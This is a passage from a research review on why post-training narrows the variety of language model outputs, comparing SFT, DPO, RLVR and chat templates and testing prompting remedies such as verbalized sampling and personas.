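| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −65 | −11 |
| Varied user requests (WildBench) | −52 | −61 | −2 |

In the first three rows, Instruct lost most of its variety during DPO, as the averages suggest. In the last three, where variety matters most to users, it had lost most of it by the end of SFT, as Think had. On contested topics, Think lost a total of 78% of its variety, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to its two teachers, but Instruct also lost 78%. Either Instruct's wider set of teachers was still too narrow for such questions, or the number of teachers was not the main cause.

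Their explanation, that little variety was left to remove, accounts for only part of DPO's small effect on Think. DPO removed about 11% of the diversity that Think had left after SFT, compared with 37% for Instruct. The preference data also differed, since Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

All of these results come from one model family at one size. A commercial assistant could lose more variety, since Springer and colleagues found the widest gap in the largest models.

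### Turning off the written reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the reasoning itself might lead every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. They measured variety only in the final answers, whether or not the model had reasoned first.

Their conclusion that variety did not recover on any task holds for most tasks but not for summaries. Across the 12 other tasks, the average distance between the finished Think model's answers was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On the three summary tasks, the distance roughly doubled without reasoning, and the summaries got worse.

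| Summaries of | Distance with reasoning | Distance without | Preferred to reference, with | Preferred to reference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* articles | 0.09 | 0.22 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96% | 74% |

Stories also became slightly more varied, from 0.20 to 0.25, but their quality fell slightly. On maths and code, turning off the reasoning lowered accuracy without adding variety. Single-attempt accuracy on algebra, for example, fell from 77% to 49%.

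Think was never trained with an empty reasoning section, so some of the extra variety in the summaries may be failed attempts. The test also cannot show what would have happened if Think had been trained without reasoning. Instruct, which always answers directly, is closer to that case, and its outputs ended up about as narrow. Writing out reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the lost variety.

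### More varied words, fewer ideas

Results from Karouzos and colleagues support the commenters who distrusted token-level measures in 2023. Their wording score, a corrected form of distinct-n, rose on 10 of the 15 tasks between the base model and the finished Think model, while semantic diversity fell on all of them. For stories, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the mean distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

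The wording score may have risen partly because base models tend to repeat a phrase over and over. Repetition within one story lowers the score even if the stories have nothing in common. The researchers at Conjecture had seen base models repeat themselves this way more often than trained ones. A fully trained assistant that writes without such repetition will therefore score better on wording even if it tells the same story 16 times.

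A third measure checks whether sentences from different answers agree or contradict one another. On contested topics, Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's tended to agree. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions in Think's answers reflected different viewpoints or just inconsistency.

### The effect of the chat template

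Software wraps each message to an assistant in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small assistants the same requests with and without this template. Each model's parameters stayed the same, so any difference must come from the format of the prompt.

The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. When Meta's Llama 3 8B assistant completed short everyday stories, for example, the mean distance between its answers doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 without the template. In another test, the researchers asked for 1,024 random news items. The overwhelming majority were about science when the template was used, but without it they also covered subjects such as sports, health and politics.

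The effect does not require the special markers. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless markers, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", the outputs were still less varied than with the bare request. janus had already noticed that text-davinci-002 was especially likely to collapse when the prompt looked like a question or an instruction. The model's random numbers were fairly evenly spread when the prompt looked like a Python programming session, but putting the same code in a chat format brought back much of the bias.

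These results suggest that the template acts as a cue for the behaviour a model learned in post-training. If so, removing it should also make the model less useful. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the SFT examples from Tülu 3, once with the template and once without. They measured accuracy on GSM8K and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Template | Distance between stories | GSM8K | IFEval |
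|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before SFT | not measured | 26% | 18% |
| In training and in use | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| In training only | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| Never | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

Dropping the template after training made the stories more varied, but the model then did slightly worse on both tests than it had before SFT. It also gave worse answers to 805 general questions, even when a reward model picked the best of 32 attempts.

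The model that never used the template was about as accurate as the one that always used it, or more so, and it gave better answers to the general questions. It did slightly worse on HumanEval. Its output was more varied, but the gain was small for short everyday stories, where the mean distance rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model and one set of examples, so it is too early to recommend the method. The comparison also leaves out the base model's variety, so the template's share of the total loss is unknown.

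### What can be blamed on method, data and format

The evidence that preference training reduces variety is fairly strong. Kirk and colleagues found that a model's outputs varied less after RLHF than before it, and DPO had a similar effect on Instruct's summaries and algebra. The size of the effect depends on earlier training, since a stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. DPO might remove little variety after SFT on the outputs of two teacher models, but a lot after SFT on summaries by thousands of people. This may be why researchers who studied different models blamed different stages.

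SFT can remove even more variety, largely because of the examples used. Researchers still don't know which property of the examples matters. Reasonable guesses include the number of teachers, how similar the teachers are, and the kinds of request they answered. The chat template also clearly reduces variety in a finished assistant, but written reasoning seems to have little effect except in summaries.

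To test the teacher explanation directly, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same requests, vary only the number of models that wrote the answers, and then give every copy the same preference training. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of the data as future work.

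## How much of the lost variety was error?

Most of the drops in variety described so far include the loss of wrong answers. A base model that gets school maths problems wrong nearly half the time makes many different mistakes, and its answers become less varied when it stops making them. Losing these answers does no harm, as with the chicken pie in the vegetarian dinner example. Some researchers argue that much of the variety post-training removes is of this kind, so a good part of what others call mode collapse is an improvement. To check this, one can discard the bad answers and measure how varied the rest are.

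### Counting only programs that work

Shypula and colleagues turned 108 problems from programming competitions into open-ended tasks. In each prompt, they described an input, such as a list of datasets with four numbers each, and asked for a function that processes it, without specifying what the function should compute. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same values. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. The measure, effective semantic diversity, is in its simplest form the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

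Suppose a base model and an assistant each write 32 programs. Four of the base model's programs work, and each does something different. The assistant writes 24 working programs that do ten different things. The base model scores 4/32, or 0.13, and the assistant scores 10/32, or 0.31, even though the assistant repeats itself more.

Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed this pattern. Preference-trained models had much lower embedding distances than base models, but their effective diversity was about 1.3 standard deviations higher. Their effective diversity was also higher than that of models with SFT alone, mainly because of the models trained with reinforcement learning, since DPO brought no significant gain over SFT. The preference-trained models' valid programs were more repetitive than the SFT models', but their effective diversity was still higher because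 many more of their programs were valid.

The scoring may exaggerate the gain. The main comparisons use a pairwise version of the score, which also counts two programs as different when one works and the other fails. A set of 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52, despite containing only one working solution.

For short stories, a judge model graded quality and similarity, and each pair's score was the product of the two quality grades and the difference between the stories. If both grades rise from 0.4 to 0.8, the score doubles even if the stories become half as different. Preference-trained models scored higher here too, although the judge found their stories much more alike. The measure is useful to someone who will generate 32 stories and keep the good ones, but it does not show that the good stories are as varied as they used to be.

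### Several views in one answer

A single long answer can also contain points that were previously spread over several shorter ones. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Meta's assistant version on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones from sources such as online forums. On the controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the assistant's 412. The assistant's answers shared about twice as many of their words with one another as the base model's did, which looks like a loss of variety.

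The researchers then sampled five base-model answers for each assistant answer to the open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate how much of their content the assistant had already covered. Base-model answers that added something new tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated the assistant's points. On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the assistant usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

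An answer that sets out several views is clearly better for a user who reads only one answer. Such answers may also explain part of the 78% fall in variety that the Olmo 3 assistants showed on contested topics, because embedding distance is low whether every answer takes the same side or every answer sets out all the sides. But the evidence comes from a small model released in 2023, and a 412-word answer will almost automatically cover most of what a 37-word answer says. Every reader also gets the same selection of views with the same emphasis. And the explanation works only when several answers can be combined into one, as arguments can, so it doesn't apply to requests for bedtime stories.

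### What remains among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues applied the quality filter to their Olmo 3 models on tasks that a program can check. They measured the mean embedding distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then between the correct answers only, and compared how far each had fallen from its value in the base model. The narrowing was genuine if the distance between correct answers fell nearly as much as the distance between all answers, but if it hardly fell, the lost variety was mostly error.

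The paper reports that 83% of the loss was genuine on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and 57–64% on maths. For code, the reported share is 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. The MBPP figure appears to be a mistake, because the distances in the paper put the genuine share at 62–65%, and 38% is about the share due to error. The table gives the distances for the finished Instruct model and the shares calculated from them. These shares differ somewhat from the reported ones on other tasks too.

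| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Genuine share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

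A separate comparison of the structure of working programs supports the higher figure for MBPP. On a scale from 0 to 1, the structural difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59. The HumanEval result is uncertain because the base model wrote few correct programs to compare. Its success rate was 1.6% in one of the paper's tables and 18% in another. The programs compared also came from problems the base model could solve at least twice, which were probably the easier ones.

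Even when correct answers make up a large share of the lost variety, the loss can be small. On GSM8K, the effective number of different correct answers fell from 1.7 to between 1.3 and 1.6, and few people want more than one way to solve a school arithmetic problem. On IFEval, it fell from 3.2 to a little over 2. IFEval requests specify details such as the format but leave much of the content open, so correct answers can differ more.

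Stories can't be filtered for correctness, but the judge model nearly always preferred the finished assistants' stories to the base model's, and Karouzos and colleagues describe the result as better stories with formulaic variation. Those preferences don't show that the lost variety was worthless, because a clumsy story can have an original plot. The intermediate versions also suggest that the last gains in quality were small relative to the variety lost. After SFT, Instruct already won 93% of comparisons, with an effective 3.2 different stories out of 16. Further training raised the win rate by four points and cut the effective number of different stories to 2.6.

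### One attempt, sixteen attempts and a vote

Variety among answers has a practical use when someone can afford several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 10% chance of success on one attempt has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts. Extra attempts help only if the user can recognize the right answer, for example by running tests on a program.

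Majority voting, in which software generates several answers and returns the most common one, works without such a check. Suppose a model gives the right number 40% of the time and spreads its other answers thinly over many wrong numbers. A single answer will usually be wrong, but the right number will almost always be the most common answer in a large sample.

On GSM8K, every version of Olmo 3 solved nearly all the problems within 16 attempts, but on a single attempt the base model was right only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for Think. Voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to 80%, and Think's by only 0.4 points. The base model with voting was still about 13 points less accurate than Think with a single attempt, which strongly supports the objection.

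Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's tiny gain to how similar its correct solutions are. This can't be the whole explanation, because a vote counts final answers, and all correct solutions to a GSM8K problem end in the same number. Think also had very little left to gain. A fairer test compares two models that each solved about 49% of the algebra problems on one attempt. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model trained on maths and seven for Think with its reasoning turned off. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied, but it also found the right answer at least once on 79% of the problems, against 68% for Think, so voting could succeed on more of them.

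Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular misconception. If a model repeats the misconception 60% of the time and gives the true answer 30% of the time, a vote over many attempts is almost never right. In the Olmo 3 tests, voting lowered the base model's score from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think's from 8.6% to 6.9%. These are small drops from very low scores, but voting lowered the score of every other version as well. A model whose outputs concentrate on one answer has the same problem without voting, so removing variety improves accuracy only where that answer is right.

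### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models often cannot solve problems that their base models can, which suggests that training removes more than errors. They compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR models were ahead when each model had one attempt or a few. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

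Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already produce, but loses some others. In one of their runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 did not help and made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, a model trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

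A model can give more similar answers and still solve more problems. SFT on the output of two teachers removed most of the variety in Think's answers, yet the finished Think model solved 60% of the geometry problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 50% for its base model.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses, since a base model with a thousand attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model outscored its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

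Guessing is unlikely to account for everything. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers but relied on a judge model. If the judge tended to reject untidy but valid reasoning, it would underrate the base model.

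A later explanation accepts the fall in pass@k but blames how long and on which problems developers train. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the formula for pass@k. A small increase in $p$ raises it at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

which is practically zero at k = 256 once a model solves a problem one time in eight. RLVR usually samples about eight attempts per problem, so a problem with even one success is probably within reach already, as far as pass@256 is concerned. Further training on it can't improve pass@256, but it keeps shifting probability towards the model's favourite solutions. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%. Pass@256 fell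 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems without a single success, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The count of newly solved problems is weaker evidence, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems, though very rarely.

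In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile the findings. They argue that RLVR mostly improves what a model already does well, and that training on hard problems widens its abilities but makes it forget how to solve easier ones. In a familiar field such as maths, the forgetting hides the gain, but in an unfamiliar one the model has little to forget, so pass@k can rise. Their clearest demonstration uses a small image classifier, for which they controlled how often each class appeared in the first stage of training. It is less certain that the same mechanism explains the results for language models.

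Other recent work is closer to the original position. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) warns that a rise in single-attempt accuracy can hide a lost ability to solve problems the base model solved only occasionally, though its evidence is limited to one model family and two maths benchmarks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

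Most papers on both sides accept that ordinary RLVR leaves a model unable to solve some problems that the base model solved rarely, and they mainly dispute whether it also lets the model solve new ones. Neither change matters much to a user who takes the first answer, because a problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts is effectively unsolved. The loss does matter to someone who has an automatic checker and can afford hundreds of attempts. These comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit on what larger models can learn.

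### The same correct answer every time

Pass@k measures whether a model can find any correct answer, but a problem may have many. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ModeBench, a set of problems with several correct solutions each. Some ask for a graph colouring or a choice of ingredients that meets certain constraints. Others ask for a calculation, an algebraic derivation or a Python program. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so no judge model has to decide whether two answers differ.

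If a share $q_c$ of a model's correct answers uses solution $c$, the chance that two correct answers differ is

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

This figure is calculated from correct answers only, so removing errors cannot lower it directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on five kinds of problem, and the figure fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward, depending on the method.

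Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, were right on 99.1% of the problems at the first three difficulty levels. On average, two of their correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time, compared with 57% for the most varied model with under 2 billion parameters, which was right on 27% of its problems. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each without a mistake, but averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. In 512 attempts at a Python problem, only one to four different solutions appeared out of several hundred possible ones.

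The results for commercial models do not show that RLVR caused the repetition, because outsiders cannot test those models as they were before RLVR. d'Aliberti and colleagues also say that more solutions are not better in themselves, and most users will not care which valid colouring they get. Alternatives become useful when circumstances change. If eight suggested meals all need an ingredient that the user has run out of, the user cannot make any of them.

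### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest for questions with one correct answer. A user who wants the result of a calculation loses nothing when the wrong results disappear, and little when the model stops using a second method. The objection also holds for much of the variety lost on HumanEval, though there are few working base-model programs to compare. It holds for advice and controversial questions too, when one answer covers the views that used to be spread across several.

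The objection is much weaker for requests that fix the form of an answer but leave the content open, since most of the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers. Short Python problems and ModeBench puzzles fall between these cases. Training removes correct solutions there too, but the loss matters only to people who need alternatives. For stories, the objection shows that the average story got better, which few critics dispute, but it doesn't explain why better stories should have so few plots.

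## Can a prompt bring the variety back?

An assistant may reuse a few plots in its stories because post-training removed the others, or because ordinary requests rarely lead it to produce them. If the model can still produce the other plots, a differently worded request should recover some of them, and anyone could try this without access to the model's parameters or settings.

### One answer, a list, or a list with probabilities

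Zhang and colleagues, who blamed typicality bias for part of the lost variety, also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, or simply for five jokes, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each. For dinner, the prompt might read:

> Suggest five vegetarian dinners and give each one a probability. Choose them at random from the full range of dinners you might suggest.

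The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask for several answers at once, usually five, each with a probability.
2. For more unusual answers, also require every probability to be below a limit such as 0.10.
3. Pick one answer from the reply, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. For more answers, repeat the request or ask for five more in the same conversation.

The argument that this should work starts with a completely collapsed model, which always gives its single most likely reply to a prompt. When the prompt asks for a list, that reply is a list, so even a collapsed model can produce several jokes. Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, as before, and the user picks one joke from each reply.

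| Request | The collapsed model's reply | Chance of each joke | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joke | The most common joke | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
| Three jokes | The same three jokes every time | 33% each | 3 |
| Three jokes with probabilities | The same three jokes, marked 60%, 30% and 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.45 |

In this example the plain list gives the most variety. The probabilities are instead meant to reproduce how often the base model would have told each joke. Zhang and colleagues prove that a reply with probabilities can match the base model's distribution, but only if the model states the right probabilities.

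Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the names of US states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the names' frequencies in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12). When asked for a single state, the model mostly answered California or Texas. Comparing probabilities with frequencies would be much harder for stories, because a text collection does not contain the same story thousands of times.

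### Gains in stories, jokes and factual lists

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For poems, stories and jokes, they collected 30 texts per prompt with each prompting method. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct prompting, measured by the mean distance between the texts' embeddings.

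One prompt was to write a story that begins "Without a goodbye". In all three printed examples from direct prompting, a woman named Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

People also noticed the difference. For each type of text, 30 raters judged 90 pairs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

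| Type of text | One answer | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list brought nearly all of the gain for jokes, roughly a third for poems and almost none for stories, so the probabilities seem to have helped with poems and stories. The proof cannot explain why, because the researchers compared all 30 texts with one another and did not use the stated probabilities to choose among them. If the probabilities helped, it was because asking for them changed what the models wrote.

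The method also worked on 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. Over 100 answers per question, verbalized sampling covered more of the possible right answers than the other prompts did, and almost all its answers were still correct. The researchers again counted the answers and ignored the stated probabilities.

In a more practical test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths questions with each kind of request, then trained small models on the questions. The small models trained on questions from direct prompting averaged 30.6% on three maths benchmarks, below the baseline of 32.8%. The average was 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling. A prompt reduced the problem of repetitive training data that Karpathy described.

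The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both kinds of list lowered writing quality somewhat, but less in the larger models. Quality even rose when the larger models reasoned before writing the list or added to it over several turns. These results come from only two pairs of models, but *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random numbers, shows a similar pattern. Asking for 10 or 35 numbers at once helped the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 but made the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 worse. Beyond 35, models tended to skip numbers or stop early.

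### How much of the base model's variety returns?

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at successive stages of its post-training. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30% throughout. The paper describes this as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting.

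The 66.8% figure is a comparison of two scores, and it is easy to mistake for the share of lost diversity that verbalized sampling restored. That share was 56%, since direct prompting had lost 34.6 points by the end of DPO and verbalized sampling restored about 19.5 of them.

The score also measures only the average distance between texts, so it can't be used to tell which poems came back. If a base model suggests soup, risotto and curry, and a prompted assistant suggests pizza, salad and dumplings, the two sets might score the same without sharing a dish. Checking whether the old poems had returned would mean comparing the assistant's poems directly with the base model's. Users may not care, since a good new poem is as good as a recovered one. Some of the base model's 45.4% may also have come from poor or incoherent poems that users wouldn't want anyway.

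Other evidence suggests that the verbalized sampling prompt doesn't recover all the available variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that restored some of an assistant's layers to their base-model state. With the same prompt, the altered assistants gave more varied answers than the originals in all three model families tested, and most of the answers were still correct.

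### A plain list can do as well

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because simply telling the model to list every answer it could think of did about as well or better. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of all the different answers and divides the total by the highest possible score for that number of answers. A repeated answer adds nothing. For simple questions with a fixed set of right answers, the measure is the share of those answers the model found.

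They compared the requests on Llama 8B and GPT-4o. They put the instructions either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. The table shows coverage with 100 answers to each simple question and 200 to each open-ended request.

| Request | Llama 8B, simple | GPT-4o, simple | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
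|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, user's message | 92.4% | 92.8% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| List with probabilities, user's message | 93.8% | 87.2% | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| List, system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| List with probabilities, system prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities lowered coverage in three out of four cases when the request was in the user's message. It raised coverage every time, though usually only slightly, when the request was in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues put their instructions. For GPT-4o, the place and format of the instructions affected coverage more than asking for probabilities did.

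The two papers do not flatly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at a time and measured the distance between them, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible and counted the good ones. Both found that asking for a list works better than asking for a single answer. The case for also asking for probabilities is much weaker, and a user who finds them awkward can probably leave them out.

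Asking for a list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. Liu and colleagues used 18 open models to collect 50 answers to each of a set of real user requests. With a model chosen at random for each request, asking for one answer at a time produced 13.7 different answers on average, and asking for all 50 in one list produced 27.8. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Quality also declined from the top of each list to the bottom, and on another set of requests, listed answers were about two-thirds shorter than those requested one at a time. A list therefore suits titles, gifts and plot ideas better than finished stories.

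### Choosing among several models

No single model gave the best lists for every request. The best one overall scored 23.8% on coverage, but choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have scored 33.0%. Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small program that reads a request and predicts which model will answer it best. The router scored 26.3%, closing about a quarter of the gap. On a different set of requests, the same router did not significantly outperform the best single model, but another version of the router did.

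The single model with the highest coverage score was a version of OLMo 2 with only 1 billion parameters. It gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, but their average quality was 3.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 wrote better answers, at 4.4 to 5.0, but only 24 to 27 of the 50 were different, so they scored slightly lower on coverage. Because coverage adds up quality over a long list, it can favour a model that few people would choose for a single answer.

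Splitting the 50 answers between two models helped a little more, but using more than two gave no further benefit. This is unsurprising, given how much models from different companies overlap. A user who tries a second assistant will probably see some new ideas, and a third will add fewer.

### Models can describe a spread they do not produce

Lists work partly because models can often describe how varied the answers should be, even when their own answers are not varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, July 2026) showed this with GPT-4o. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A in all 200 attempts. When asked for the distribution instead, it gave the correct proportions.

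The researchers measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions match. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per request, and 0.03 when it gave either a list of 20 answers or stated probabilities. Telling the model that it was biased, showing it examples or having it work through a random draw step by step hardly helped, and the error never fell below 0.43. The step-by-step method failed partly because the model has to make up a random number along the way. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% when told not to pick 42.

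In these tasks, the prompt already contains the distribution and the model only has to copy it, so they make describing look easier than it is. Opinion surveys are a harder test. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents by including a persona in each prompt, with details such as age, education and political party. Jang and colleagues paired 20 survey questions with five personas each and asked GPT-4o each of the 100 combinations 50 times. For 57% of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times.

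A real person might also answer consistently, so repetition within one persona is not necessarily wrong. The larger problem is that the personas' combined answers did not resemble those of a real population. On 100 survey questions, the combined answers of 100 personas had an error of 0.46 compared with the real results. Asking once for the distribution of the public's answers, without personas, gave an error of 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not help.

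Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 attempts to pick a random number, whereas GPT-5.4 chose 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time. Both produced almost perfectly proportioned lists.

However, a model that writes a well-proportioned list does not draw the items at random. Jang and colleagues compared ten lists for each task and found almost the same items in the same order every time. For a fair coin, GPT-4o alternated heads and tails. Open-ended lists probably vary more, but in the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave 50 answers in lists of about seven, and nearly half were repeats.

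Asking for a list can add variety across a whole population of users, but the random choice from the list has to come from outside the model. Suppose everyone who asks for five dinners gets the same list, with soup first. They will all eat soup if they cook the first dish, while the five dishes will be about equally common if each person picks one at random.

### Rewording, personas and random words

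Another approach is to change the prompt each time. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the survey options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona. This reduced the error on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36. It also helped with open-ended questions, such as which city someone lives in. With ten different wordings, four small models gave about 2.7 times as many effectively different answers on average. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.

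Personas can widen the range of ideas a model generates. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found this effect in a standard creativity task, where the goal is to find new uses for an object such as a tin can. Carefully chosen sets of personas could improve creativity on three benchmarks.

Personas are much less reliable as a substitute for a real population. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models detailed human profiles and had them take a personality test, make moral judgements and introduce themselves. The models' answers fell into clusters, while people's answers were spread out, and adding more personas did not help. The models that followed each profile most faithfully produced the most polarized populations, perhaps because they exaggerated what each profile suggested. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that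 more complex personas made behaviour less varied, and that assistants lost more variety this way than their base models did.

Even irrelevant text in a prompt can increase variety. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 requests for lists of ten items, such as popular Hollywood actors. Placing random concepts before the request increased the number of different items over 100 attempts. A related method, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists among current remedies, adds random strings of characters. In both methods, the randomness again comes from outside the model.

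### When a model no longer follows the request

A narrow default does little harm if users can easily override it. A model that always suggests soup by default is not much of a problem for someone who asks for a curry and gets a good one. But the training that narrows the default might also make the model worse at following such requests.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested in October 2026 whether a prompt can bring the variety back, using GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts individual freedom first and one that puts the group first. They trained copies of each model to favour one side, then told them explicitly to answer from the other. The models could usually take either side at first, but as training continued they increasingly gave the favoured answer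 regardless of the instruction. This happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and extended to topics that were not in the training questions. A weaker KL penalty made the effect stronger.

Most of the failures were not refusals, and the models had also become unable to tell which answer matched the view described in the prompt. The researchers then gave the most heavily trained Llama models a little extra training in matching answers to views. Success at both identifying and adopting the requested view rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The prompts for the two tasks were worded similarly, which may explain some of the recovery. Still, the recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other view hard to reach without erasing it.

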